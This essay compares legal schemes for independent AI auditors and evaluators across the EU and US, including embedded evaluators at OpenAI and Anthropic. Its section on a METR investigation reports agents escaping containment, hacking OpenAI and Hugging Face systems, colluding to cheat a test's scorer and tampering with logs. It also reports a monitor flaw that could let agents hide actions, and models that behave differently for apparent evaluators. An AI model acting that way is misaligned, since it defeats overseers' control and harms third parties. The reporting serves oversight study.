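The AI Act gives notified bodies more direct control over what companies can sell. These are mostly private certifiers that national governments authorise to check products against EU requirements. Makers of some high-risk systems, such as certain face-recognition software, will need a certificate from one of them before putting the product on the market. Most other makers of high-risk systems will be able to check their own work, and general-purpose models need no certificate.

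Where a certificate is compulsory, the certifier's finding largely decides whether the product may go on sale, because a company can't sell a system that fails the assessment and no political body has to confirm the result. The company also chooses and pays its certifier, an arrangement that Nguyen and colleagues criticise in their comparison with credit ratings. Governments can withdraw authority from a certifier that does poor work, but they may not notice the problem until unsafe products are already on sale.

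None of these makers needs a certificate under the AI Act yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives new dates of 2 December 2027 for most of these systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules. The proposal for the delay, published by the Council of the EU, cited late technical standards and guidance. Certifiers can't confirm that a system meets an unfinished standard. The scientific panel can issue an alert without a finished standard, because its members need only a well-founded suspicion and enough votes.

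## Licensed verifiers and a proposed US standards body

Several American laws and bills also rely on private certifiers called independent verification organisations (IVOs), which a government licenses or designates to check AI systems or developers against set outcomes. The main advocate of IVOs is Fathom, a group that sponsored California's law on them. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a market in which IVOs compete for the business of developers, who volunteer to be checked in return for public trust and "legal clarity".

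The American schemes differ most in the legal effect of a verifier's report. Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot in May 2026 in which the report would have no legal effect, and companies that take part earn only a mark of trust to show their customers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a body whose approval the most capable models would eventually need before deployment in the United States.

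| What the verifier's report changes in law | Scheme | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Connecticut's pilot | Authorised in May 2026 |
| It counts as evidence if someone sues | California's SB 813 | Signed in September 2026 |
| A court presumes that the developer took due care | First version of SB 813 | Dropped |
| The developer must have the audit, whatever it finds | Illinois's SB 315; the federal FRONTIER Act | Signed in July 2026; in committee |
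| The model can't go on sale without a good result | Proposals by Hassabis and Anthropic | Not in any bill |

### An audit as evidence in California

California's governor signed two laws about AI auditors on 9 September 2026. The first, SB 813, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide who can become an independent verification organization (IVO). According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applicants must show competence and disclose the tests and methods they plan to use. The agency will also consider whether they are independent of the companies they assess. An IVO may charge those companies market rates, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The agency can revoke an IVO's designation for reasons such as conflicts of interest, misleading reports or poor cybersecurity.

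SB 813 doesn't require any company to hire an IVO, and it doesn't specify how safe an AI system must be. Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature, but only on its own methods, funding and governance, not on the AI systems it checks.

The law gives an audit one legal effect. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place using a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. For example, if an AI agent deletes a clinic's patient records and the clinic sues the developer, the developer can cite its audit, and the clinic can reply that the auditor never checked how the agent handles files. A court might well have heard this evidence anyway, so the clause probably changes little.

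The clause covers whether an audit took place but doesn't mention the result. It also depends on standards "identified" under a law that only tells the agency to consider existing standards when it writes the criteria for IVOs, so developers can't yet know which standards will count.

The second law, AB 1405, deals with auditors' conduct. It gives the same agency until 1 January 2029 to open a public register, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date, nobody may sell or carry out the audits the law covers without registering. Auditors must sign a statement that they followed the rules, and they may not seek or accept a job with a client while auditing it. An earlier draft would have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, which would have been a better safeguard. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can remove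 the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

### The protection California dropped

When Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in February 2025, the verifiers were called "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", as Plural's *SB 813* shows. Their certificates would have had much greater legal effect under the bill as introduced. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes a legal presumption that might have protected developers from liability when someone sued over a certified model.

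Under a presumption of due care, the court would assume that a certified developer had been careful unless the clinic proved otherwise, probably with documents that only the developer has. The presumption would give developers a strong reason to volunteer for checks. It would also make a lenient certificate more valuable to them, and they would be choosing and paying the certifier.

By June 2026, the bill no longer included the presumption. It now proposed a seven-member commission to write two sets of standards, one for minimum compliance with state law and one for systems that went well beyond it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) records the objections. The California Chamber of Commerce doubted that seven people could know enough about every industry that uses AI, and asked whether the standards would be advisory or become binding in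 practice. TechNet, a trade association, warned that developers would face different and perhaps incompatible standards in each state.

McNerney agreed in July to add the clause about evidence in court. By September the commission and both sets of standards had also been removed. California therefore kept the verifiers but removed the standards they were meant to apply and most of the reward for using them. Fathom hopes developers will volunteer to gain a market advantage and access to insurance. Those incentives may work for a small company selling to hospitals, but they are weak for a developer that already has hundreds of millions of users.

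### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois made audits compulsory for the largest AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, although the Trump administration strongly opposes state laws that regulate AI developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit requirement as a significant step beyond the laws of California and New York. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it.

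The audit duty applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. From 1 January 2028 each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Each company must also hire an independent auditor every year.

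The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires auditors to have demonstrated competence but not a licence. The developer chooses its auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must show the auditor everything the auditor reasonably needs, but can require documents to be read on site and forbid note-taking.

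The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act's rules on frameworks and transparency, and assesses the developer's internal controls, but doesn't have to test any models. The developer writes its own framework, including the level of ability at which it will treat a model as dangerous. It could set that level very high, follow its framework exactly and still receive a clean report.

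The company has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It also sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The company may remove trade secrets and security details even when these officials ask for the report, so they may know less than the auditor when they decide whether to act.

An unfavourable report doesn't stop a release. Only the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $3 million per violation, and private citizens cannot sue, according to the Daily Herald. A single penalty would be at most 0.6% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that must be audited. From 2027, a large developer must have a current disclosure statement to operate a frontier model in Illinois, but that statement covers details such as the company's names, addresses and owners.

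New York's RAISE Act and California's 2025 transparency law also make large developers describe how they manage catastrophic risks. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, calls Illinois's compulsory audit its most significant departure from both laws. Supporters of independent verification see the lack of an audit requirement as a gap, because a company in New York can describe its own precautions without anyone outside having to confirm the description. An early version of California's law would have required an annual independent audit, but legislators removed the requirement before passing the law.

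### The Obernolte–Trahan bill

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, want a single national system and published a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June 2026. Under the draft, CAISI, the government testing centre, would have licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs), set rules on their qualifications and conflicts of interest, and disciplined those that broke the rules. These duties would have added a lot of work for a small centre. Large developers would have had to retain a licensed IVO twice a year and give it access to staff and unredacted records.

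Under the draft, as Fathom describes it, an IVO that found a breach or an imminent threat would notify the US attorney general and the attorneys general of states that had opted in. Depending on the problem, the attorneys general could ask a court for penalties or an injunction (an order to stop). The verifier would report, a public lawyer would decide whether to bring a case, and a judge would decide whether the model stayed in use. No other American proposal separates these roles as clearly. The process could be slow, though, and the judge might have to choose between rival experts, which the WTO's judges were reluctant to do in the dispute over hormones in beef.

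The draft would also have shielded IVOs from liability, according to the IAPP. A shield makes sense for unwelcome findings, since a rich developer could otherwise threaten to sue any verifier that criticised it, but it would be harder to justify for careless approvals. On AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups had argued that auditors should face legal consequences for negligence.

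Much of the opposition concerned the draft's effect on state AI regulation. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that the draft allowed the federal government to override such regulation for three years. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project strongly opposed the draft, although the newspaper said the draft would leave existing laws such as Illinois's in place.

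Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the bill would create a "uniform national standard" for transparency, auditing and the reporting of catastrophic risk. BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service, says the bill would override state laws that impose new duties in those areas, but leave states free to protect consumers and children. The Illinois audit looks like one of those duties, so the bill might displace it before it begins. The Illinois act lets developers comply by following a federal law instead, if the state finds the federal requirements, including those on audits, equivalent to its own.

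According to the same summary, licensed IVOs would continually assess "very large" developers, and the Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The power to stop a model would therefore belong to a cabinet member, who could act without waiting for a court.

The IVOs would have a harder job than Illinois's auditors. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, who calls the bill the most promising proposal so far, says they would judge whether a developer's framework, if followed properly, is adequate to reduce catastrophic risk. That would close the loophole in Illinois, where a company can pass by following a weak framework. But to judge whether a framework is adequate, an IVO must decide how much risk is acceptable, which the National Research Council's 1983 committee would have called risk management.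 Two competent IVOs could agree on the chance of a disaster but disagree about whether the framework was adequate. Developers who can choose between them will tend to prefer the more tolerant one.

On 9 September, the day California's two laws were signed, the FRONTIER Act was still before House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

### A standards body that becomes a gatekeeper

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (14 July 2026), Hassabis proposed a single American standards body in place of competing verifiers. Obernolte and Trahan introduced their bill nine days later. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which is funded by the brokerage industry and oversees brokers under the supervision of a federal agency. The AI body's board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. AI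 companies would probably provide most of its money, because it would need expensive staff and a lot of computing power.

The body would choose benchmarks and set a threshold score on each. A model that reached the thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", regardless of its country of origin or whether its weights were public. The body would then work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test the model for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, signs of deception, and attempts to get around safeguards. The body might update the tests every three months, and would eventually write some that developers had never seen, so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

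In the first stage, developers would voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release, the same period as in the federal government's voluntary scheme. The body would report its findings, and the developer would still decide whether to release the model. The second stage would begin once the testing procedure had proved "effective and robust". Frontier models would then have to pass the tests before anyone could deploy them in the US market.

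The second stage would use the same tests to decide which models pass. When Britain's AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated network attack in three of ten attempts, it only had to report that result. A gatekeeper would also have to decide whether three out of ten was a pass. More experiments couldn't settle that, because the answer depends on how much danger people should accept in return for what the model can do.

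Hassabis's body would set the threshold for review, write the test, choose the pass mark and grade the result. The EU's certifiers for high-risk systems can also keep a product off the market, but they apply requirements that legislators wrote. Hassabis doesn't say who would decide that the procedure was ready for the second stage, or how a developer could appeal a failure. He also suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the situation became serious enough, which is even further from measurement.

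Congress could keep most of the plan and avoid this concentration of power. The standards body could publish its results and certify that it had tested a model properly, while a federal agency set the pass mark through public rules and granted permission. Developers would still have a reason to withhold information, as with any test that could block a sale, but they would know who made the decision and where to challenge it.

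### Anthropic's alternative

Anthropic had asked for compulsory testing a month earlier. In 2024 the company expected third-party testing to become a legal requirement eventually, but thought it was not yet obvious what would be appropriate or effective. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the risks were now "clearly here", in an essay that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes at length. He compares advanced models to aeroplanes, and wants the government to block or reverse the release of any model that doesn't meet high safety standards.

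A qualified third party would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. With a threshold like the EU's, developers would know in advance which models needed testing, though small, efficient models could go untested. Under Hassabis's plan, developers couldn't be sure whether a model needed testing until someone had run the benchmarks.

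Anthropic published a more detailed framework alongside the essay. Developers would have to engage at least one independent evaluator and give it access to their most capable models and their unredacted risk reports. The evaluator would publish a review saying whether it disagreed with the developer's estimate of each risk and whether the redactions were justified. It could also criticise the developer's conduct during the review. The Illinois act gives auditors no right to publish, leaving that to the company.

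Under Anthropic's plan, the evaluator would assess the risk and the government could block the model, which separates the two jobs better than Hassabis's second stage does. What the evaluator would examine is less clear. Amodei's comparison with aeroplanes suggests a certificate for each model before release, while the framework describes regular reviews of a company's latest risk report. With regular reviews, a company that releases several models a year could release one before the next review.

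OpenAI's proposal, from around the same time, is milder. Fathom reports that it would give the government an advisory role and let developers hire their own auditors. All three companies would be subject to the rules they propose and can afford to comply. Their support for outside checks is welcome, but it isn't good evidence that the version each prefers would protect the public best.

### Who pays the verifier

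Nguyen and colleagues drew the comparison with credit ratings in response to Hassabis's plan. It fits the state laws even better, because developers in Illinois and California choose their own auditors, just as bond issuers could go to another agency if they disliked a rating.

Both states ban fees that depend on the result, but auditors still have a financial reason to report favourably. An auditor that charges a client $2 million a year could lose $10 million over the next five years if the client leaves because of an unfavourable report.

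With a single body like FINRA, a developer that disliked the verdict could not go to another verifier, but the companies would still pay for the body. FINRA addresses this by having more public governors than industry representatives on its board. Nguyen and colleagues point out that this may not be enough, because the public members can acquire their own conflicts of interest and gradually lose sight of the public's priorities.

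The proposal would split the work into three separately funded parts. Only funders outside the AI industry would pay for the standards that define "safe" and "tested". AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an AI engineering group. Institutions with a record of public-interest work would carry out the evaluations. The proposal's examples are RAND, which has experience with classified research, and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), which works on civil rights. Companies would sign a single multi-year agreement to provide money and access to their models, including systems they use only internally, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

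A long commitment would make it harder for a company to punish an evaluator for reporting bad results. The proposal would be stronger if someone other than the developer also assigned the evaluator to each case. Anthropic's framework moves in that direction with pooled or government funding, and Fathom says it includes safeguards against shopping for a lenient evaluator. Fathom concedes that a competitive market suits voluntary checks better than compulsory ones.

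In their letter about AB 1405, the Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other industry groups also objected that there are hardly any competent AI auditors, calling the supply "virtually non-existent". The shortage is a good reason to give auditors time to prepare, as Illinois has done, but a weaker reason to require no audits, since few firms will train auditors if nobody has to buy audits. Nguyen and colleagues propose that developers lend technical staff at first, while scholarships and stable careers build a profession whose members do not expect to move on to an AI company.

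### What a verifier can reliably check

Evaluators don't yet know how to measure everything a certificate would cover. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that tests that reliably measure what assessors intend remain very difficult to build. It is also hard to predict how people will use a system, and experts don't agree on which risks matter most. A compulsory pass mark would force evaluators to give a yes-or-no answer despite this uncertainty.

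Nguyen and colleagues also want the standards body to say openly that its early evaluations deserve only provisional confidence. They prefer to certify processes, whereas Fathom wants IVOs to examine the models with their own tools, which it compares to crash-testing a car instead of auditing the manufacturer's paperwork.

A company with excellent procedures can still build a dangerous model, and a model's test results may no longer apply after its next update. On current evidence, regulators can rely more on audits of whether a company ran its tests, fixed what it found and reported incidents than on tests of the models themselves, because auditors can check a company's conduct against records. Regulators should also have someone test the models, but treat the results as findings with error margins until different evaluators regularly get the same answer. Illinois's audit comes closer to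 this than its critics might expect, although an annual audit is far from continuous monitoring.

Badly designed audits can also do harm. Miranda Bogen and her co-authors warn in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) that outside assessment could miss the most important risks, ignore the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. They cite a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

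That warning applies to California's original plan, under which a narrow audit could have protected a developer in a lawsuit about something the auditor never examined. A legislature that wants to reward certification could limit the legal protection to the risks the verifier tested. It would also have to decide which harms the audit must cover before auditors and their clients do.

### Secret findings and foreign governments

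Hassabis hopes that an American body would be a starting point for shared international standards. Allied governments may be hard to persuade, especially under the second stage of his plan, when a French developer would need a pass from a body largely funded by its American competitors. The French government might trust the body's measurements but still refuse to let it decide which companies may sell which systems.

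Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest organisations from the start. They would also protect funding for assessments of privacy and other rights, because people worried about their jobs or privacy may not trust a body that measures only what companies and security agencies fear. Seats alone may not be enough, since the EU had a full vote in Codex and still refused to follow its standard on ractopamine. Letting foreign institutes repeat the tests would probably help more, and the British and American institutes have already tested models together.

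Secrecy would make this harder. A detailed account of how a model breaks into networks would be a national security asset, unlike the information FINRA's examinations produce. A body with early access to every leading model would also be a prime target for spies. Nguyen and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of the most dangerous abilities. A small group of intelligence officials could suggest what to test for but would not write the tests.

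Three levels of disclosure would work reasonably well for a body that only reports. If the body could also block a sale, a foreign company might receive a failing grade and learn from the confidential findings which area it had failed in, but have no right to see the classified evidence. Its government would then have to trust an American institution's judgment that the model was dangerous, even though American companies would benefit from keeping it off the market.

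## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing access to an AI company's internal models, data or staff, who can examine a model during training as well as the finished product. Illinois's auditors, by contrast, will review a developer once a year. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit embedded evaluators, although no law required them to. The evaluators can publish much of what they find, but they can't stop a release.

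Dario Amodei made the first promise on 12 September, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted AI companies to slow the growth of their models' abilities so that safety work could keep up, and he proposed agreements among companies and later among governments. Such agreements need someone to check compliance. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that embedded evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow. They would also report incidents and help assess how the company trains its models.

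Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access without waiting for its rivals. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman called this a good idea and said OpenAI would do it too. Companies can grant this access themselves, but only Congress can create an agency that can block releases, which Amodei had asked for in June.

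### Six days at OpenAI

An investigation at OpenAI in August had been a small version of what Amodei proposed. In July, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

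OpenAI let three outsiders investigate, two from METR, the American nonprofit that also advises the European Commission, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises, and noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* says they were unpaid. OpenAI could redact their report, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

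About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, communicated through an unauthorised message board. Within four hours, they had developed a universal cheat for ExploitGym, the test they were taking. They then worked together for days to trick the scoring program into accepting the cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, summarised the report's findings in a post. According to noze, about 700 of the agents joined the attack, apparently to learn how the scorer worked, and 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. If so, even an evaluator with full access to a company's records can't assume they are accurate.

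The model mainly responsible was one that OpenAI used only for internal research. An evaluator who saw models only in the weeks before their release might never have examined it.

The report covered what the agents did and how they reasoned. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. Those investigations would need more access. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to rerun the models, interview staff, search the training data for similar behaviour and, ideally, test what happens when a company leaves out parts of that data.

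METR's report didn't oblige anyone to act, and any decision is hard to trace to it. Amodei cited the incident when he proposed embedded evaluators two and a half weeks later. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November and called the incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But OpenAI had published its own account on the same day as METR, so both men might have done the same without the outside report.

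OpenAI gave evaluators much less freedom in another project that summer. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each had one researcher at the company to test the system that monitors its agents. They found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, which the company could redact. The evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes when the summary came out on 22 October.

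### The conditions evaluators asked for

Six days after Amodei's essay, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They include Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024, and Stuart Russell. Some signatories work for the organisations that companies would admit, such as METR and Transluce, so they have an interest in generous terms, but they also know better than most people which restrictions hinder evaluations.

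The letter sets five conditions:

- **Independence.** AI companies may not own or govern the evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings. Evaluators keep full editorial control.
- **Several evaluators.** Each company admits organisations with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
- **Transparency.** Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, evidence and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company has a limited time to redact material, and only to protect interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
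- **Protection from retaliation.** The company doesn't sue evaluators over unwelcome findings, and their funding doesn't depend on pleasing it.
- **Access.** Evaluators see what senior employees doing similar risk assessments would see, apart from sensitive data about customers and other third parties. They can also talk candidly with staff, one to one.

None of these conditions would let an evaluator delay a release. The letter asks companies to treat embedded evaluation as a supplement to other kinds of oversight.

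### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. It said they would also support its commitments under September's White House Accord.

| Organisation | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards | One training run; a second assessment is not yet settled |
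| Transluce | Examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks at first; no public results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI meets the letter's second condition best, since it has chosen four groups with different skills. It falls well short on scope. The letter called for evaluators to examine a company's training, deployment, safeguards and any serious incidents. METR can set its own priorities, but only within the one training run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, giving Hugging Face as its example. None of the four tasks includes checking whether OpenAI follows its own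 safety practices and commitments, which was central to Amodei's idea.

The terms on staff contact are also narrower than the letter's. OpenAI gives Apollo a list of approved employees, and the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. None of the four organisations can read Slack, the messaging service OpenAI's employees use. Employees often raise doubts in messages long before anyone writes a formal report, so an evaluator who can't read those messages may not know whom to question.

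Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. A stricter rule applies to anything Apollo learns from conversations with employees. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a weekend, Apollo can publish that if it finds the gap in the logs. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI to formally confirm the fact. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it can't report what the engineer said.

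Under OpenAI's rule, a company under investigation decides whether some of the testimony can appear. The rule has a reasonable purpose, because an engineer can be mistaken and evaluators shouldn't report rumours as findings. But an evaluator would normally address that risk by describing the evidence as one person's account.

Transluce's terms are hard to reconcile with the letter that its chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, had signed in a personal capacity. The letter calls for public release of findings and evidence, but the agreement keeps results about internal-only models from the public. The Hugging Face incident involved such a model. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment in early 2027, with broader access. Accepting weaker terms may be reasonable to get the work started, but an evaluator that hopes for a second contract also has a reason to soften its criticism during the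 first.

Goodfire fits the letter's idea of independence least well. It will publish some of what it learns, but its work is mainly meant to improve OpenAI's models. thezvi considers this close to ordinary contract work, and relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which speaks well of its independence, but a takeover offer is the sort of commercial tie that evaluators should have to disclose.

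### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that the evaluators' scopes are very narrow and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. She asks readers of Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* to imagine being an employee who has no Slack and may discuss company information only with approved colleagues.

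Some of the sharpest criticism came from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, ostensibly for sharing information improperly while working with outsiders. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face incident. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". The three have an obvious grievance, but they also saw firsthand how OpenAI deals with evaluators. Whatever their reason, the dismissals may make other employees more careful about what they tell outsiders.

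OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said evaluators get deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

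Most of this is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint. Altman promised access like an employee's, and employees don't need permission to talk to colleagues. Nathan Calvin called METR's scope "extremely narrow" but described the four projects as reasonable collaborations if OpenAI treats them as a first step. That seems the fairest judgement. OpenAI has commissioned four useful studies and let outsiders see a good deal, but it has not yet given them the access Altman promised.

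### What Anthropic put in place

Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving METR's staff employee-like access. Six of them received company computers, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic's employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of how the company builds its models.

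METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories defined beforehand, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. These terms apply only to the highest of three tiers of access. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can also publish without permission. In the lowest tier, groups such as SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, carry out limited reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish, as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) explains. Anthropic therefore meets most of the letter's conditions for one organisation, METR.

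Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the one it had described in October. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

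Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is a serious reason, since a detailed account of how AI accelerates research would help anyone trying to do the same. But METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outside experts can't check whether they would have read it the same way, just as a neighbouring state can't check the seabed commission's confidential survey data. METR did what it could by listing which important evidence it was and wasn't able to discuss. Without that list, readers might have taken the gaps in the public argument for a lack of evidence.

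Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The access is similar, but a bank examiner reports to an agency that can order the bank to change its practices. METR can only report its findings to the company and the public.

### How much confidence each kind of access supports

Evaluators with full access have very different evidence from evaluators who rely on a company's answers to their questions, even if both reach the same conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this difference. Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce.

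| Level | What auditors can see | What they can conclude | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly what the company gives them | Mainly how a particular system behaves | A baseline for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, with less reliance on the company's statements | How well the company handles risk more generally | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
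| AAL-3 and AAL-4 | The full range of relevant systems and processes, with few assumptions taken on trust | At AAL-4, that the company has not deceived them in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the highest level anyone was achieving. METR's position at Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2. OpenAI's agreements are harder to place because they give evaluators deep access to a few things but very little view of the company as a whole. Apollo might be able to say with considerable confidence that one training process did not reward a model for deceiving its developer, but it could not conclude from this that OpenAI manages its risks well.

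The scale measures how thoroughly evaluators have examined a company, not how safe the company is. A developer could receive a damning report at AAL-2 and a reassuring one at AAL-1, and the damning one would deserve more trust. Brundage and colleagues also want each report to list the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and to lapse automatically when they no longer hold.

More access doesn't remove every source of error. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none. He also warns that auditors who are given a desk and invited to Friday drinks may find it hard to criticise people who are now almost friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture" in Krywko's *Can independent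 AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Both of Chiodo's points are sound, but the access auditors need also makes such friendships more likely. A company could keep the access and reduce the danger by having evaluators rotate their staff every year or so, though few organisations have enough qualified people to do this.

A model's behaviour can also mislead an evaluator. In August, Transluce reported that some leading models behave slightly differently depending on who the user appears to be, and tend to answer more cautiously when the user seems to work for an AI company. An evaluator working on a company's own computers might look like such a user. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones don't, so the effect is harder to spot. Steinhardt told Krywko that the field doesn't really know how to solve this.

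### The White House Accord

President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It asks companies that train and deploy the most advanced models to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure they don't break into other systems.
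2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company deals with the problems they identify.

The external auditor assesses the controls, not whether the model should be on the market. Suppose a company has a monitor that should detect agents trying to reach the internet, and the auditor finds that it misses a third of the attempts. The auditor reports this to the board committee, which must make sure the company repairs the monitor. The four layers don't make the repair a condition of releasing the model, so the company's directors would have to decide whether to wait for it.

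Sending the report to the board has some advantages, since directors can order changes that an outside auditor can't and can read details that a public version would leave out. The Evaluator Forum's letter also called for evaluators to have direct access to boards, but it called for the findings to reach the public too, and the accord's four layers don't provide for that. Even an independent committee of directors has duties to a company that may lose money by delaying a product.

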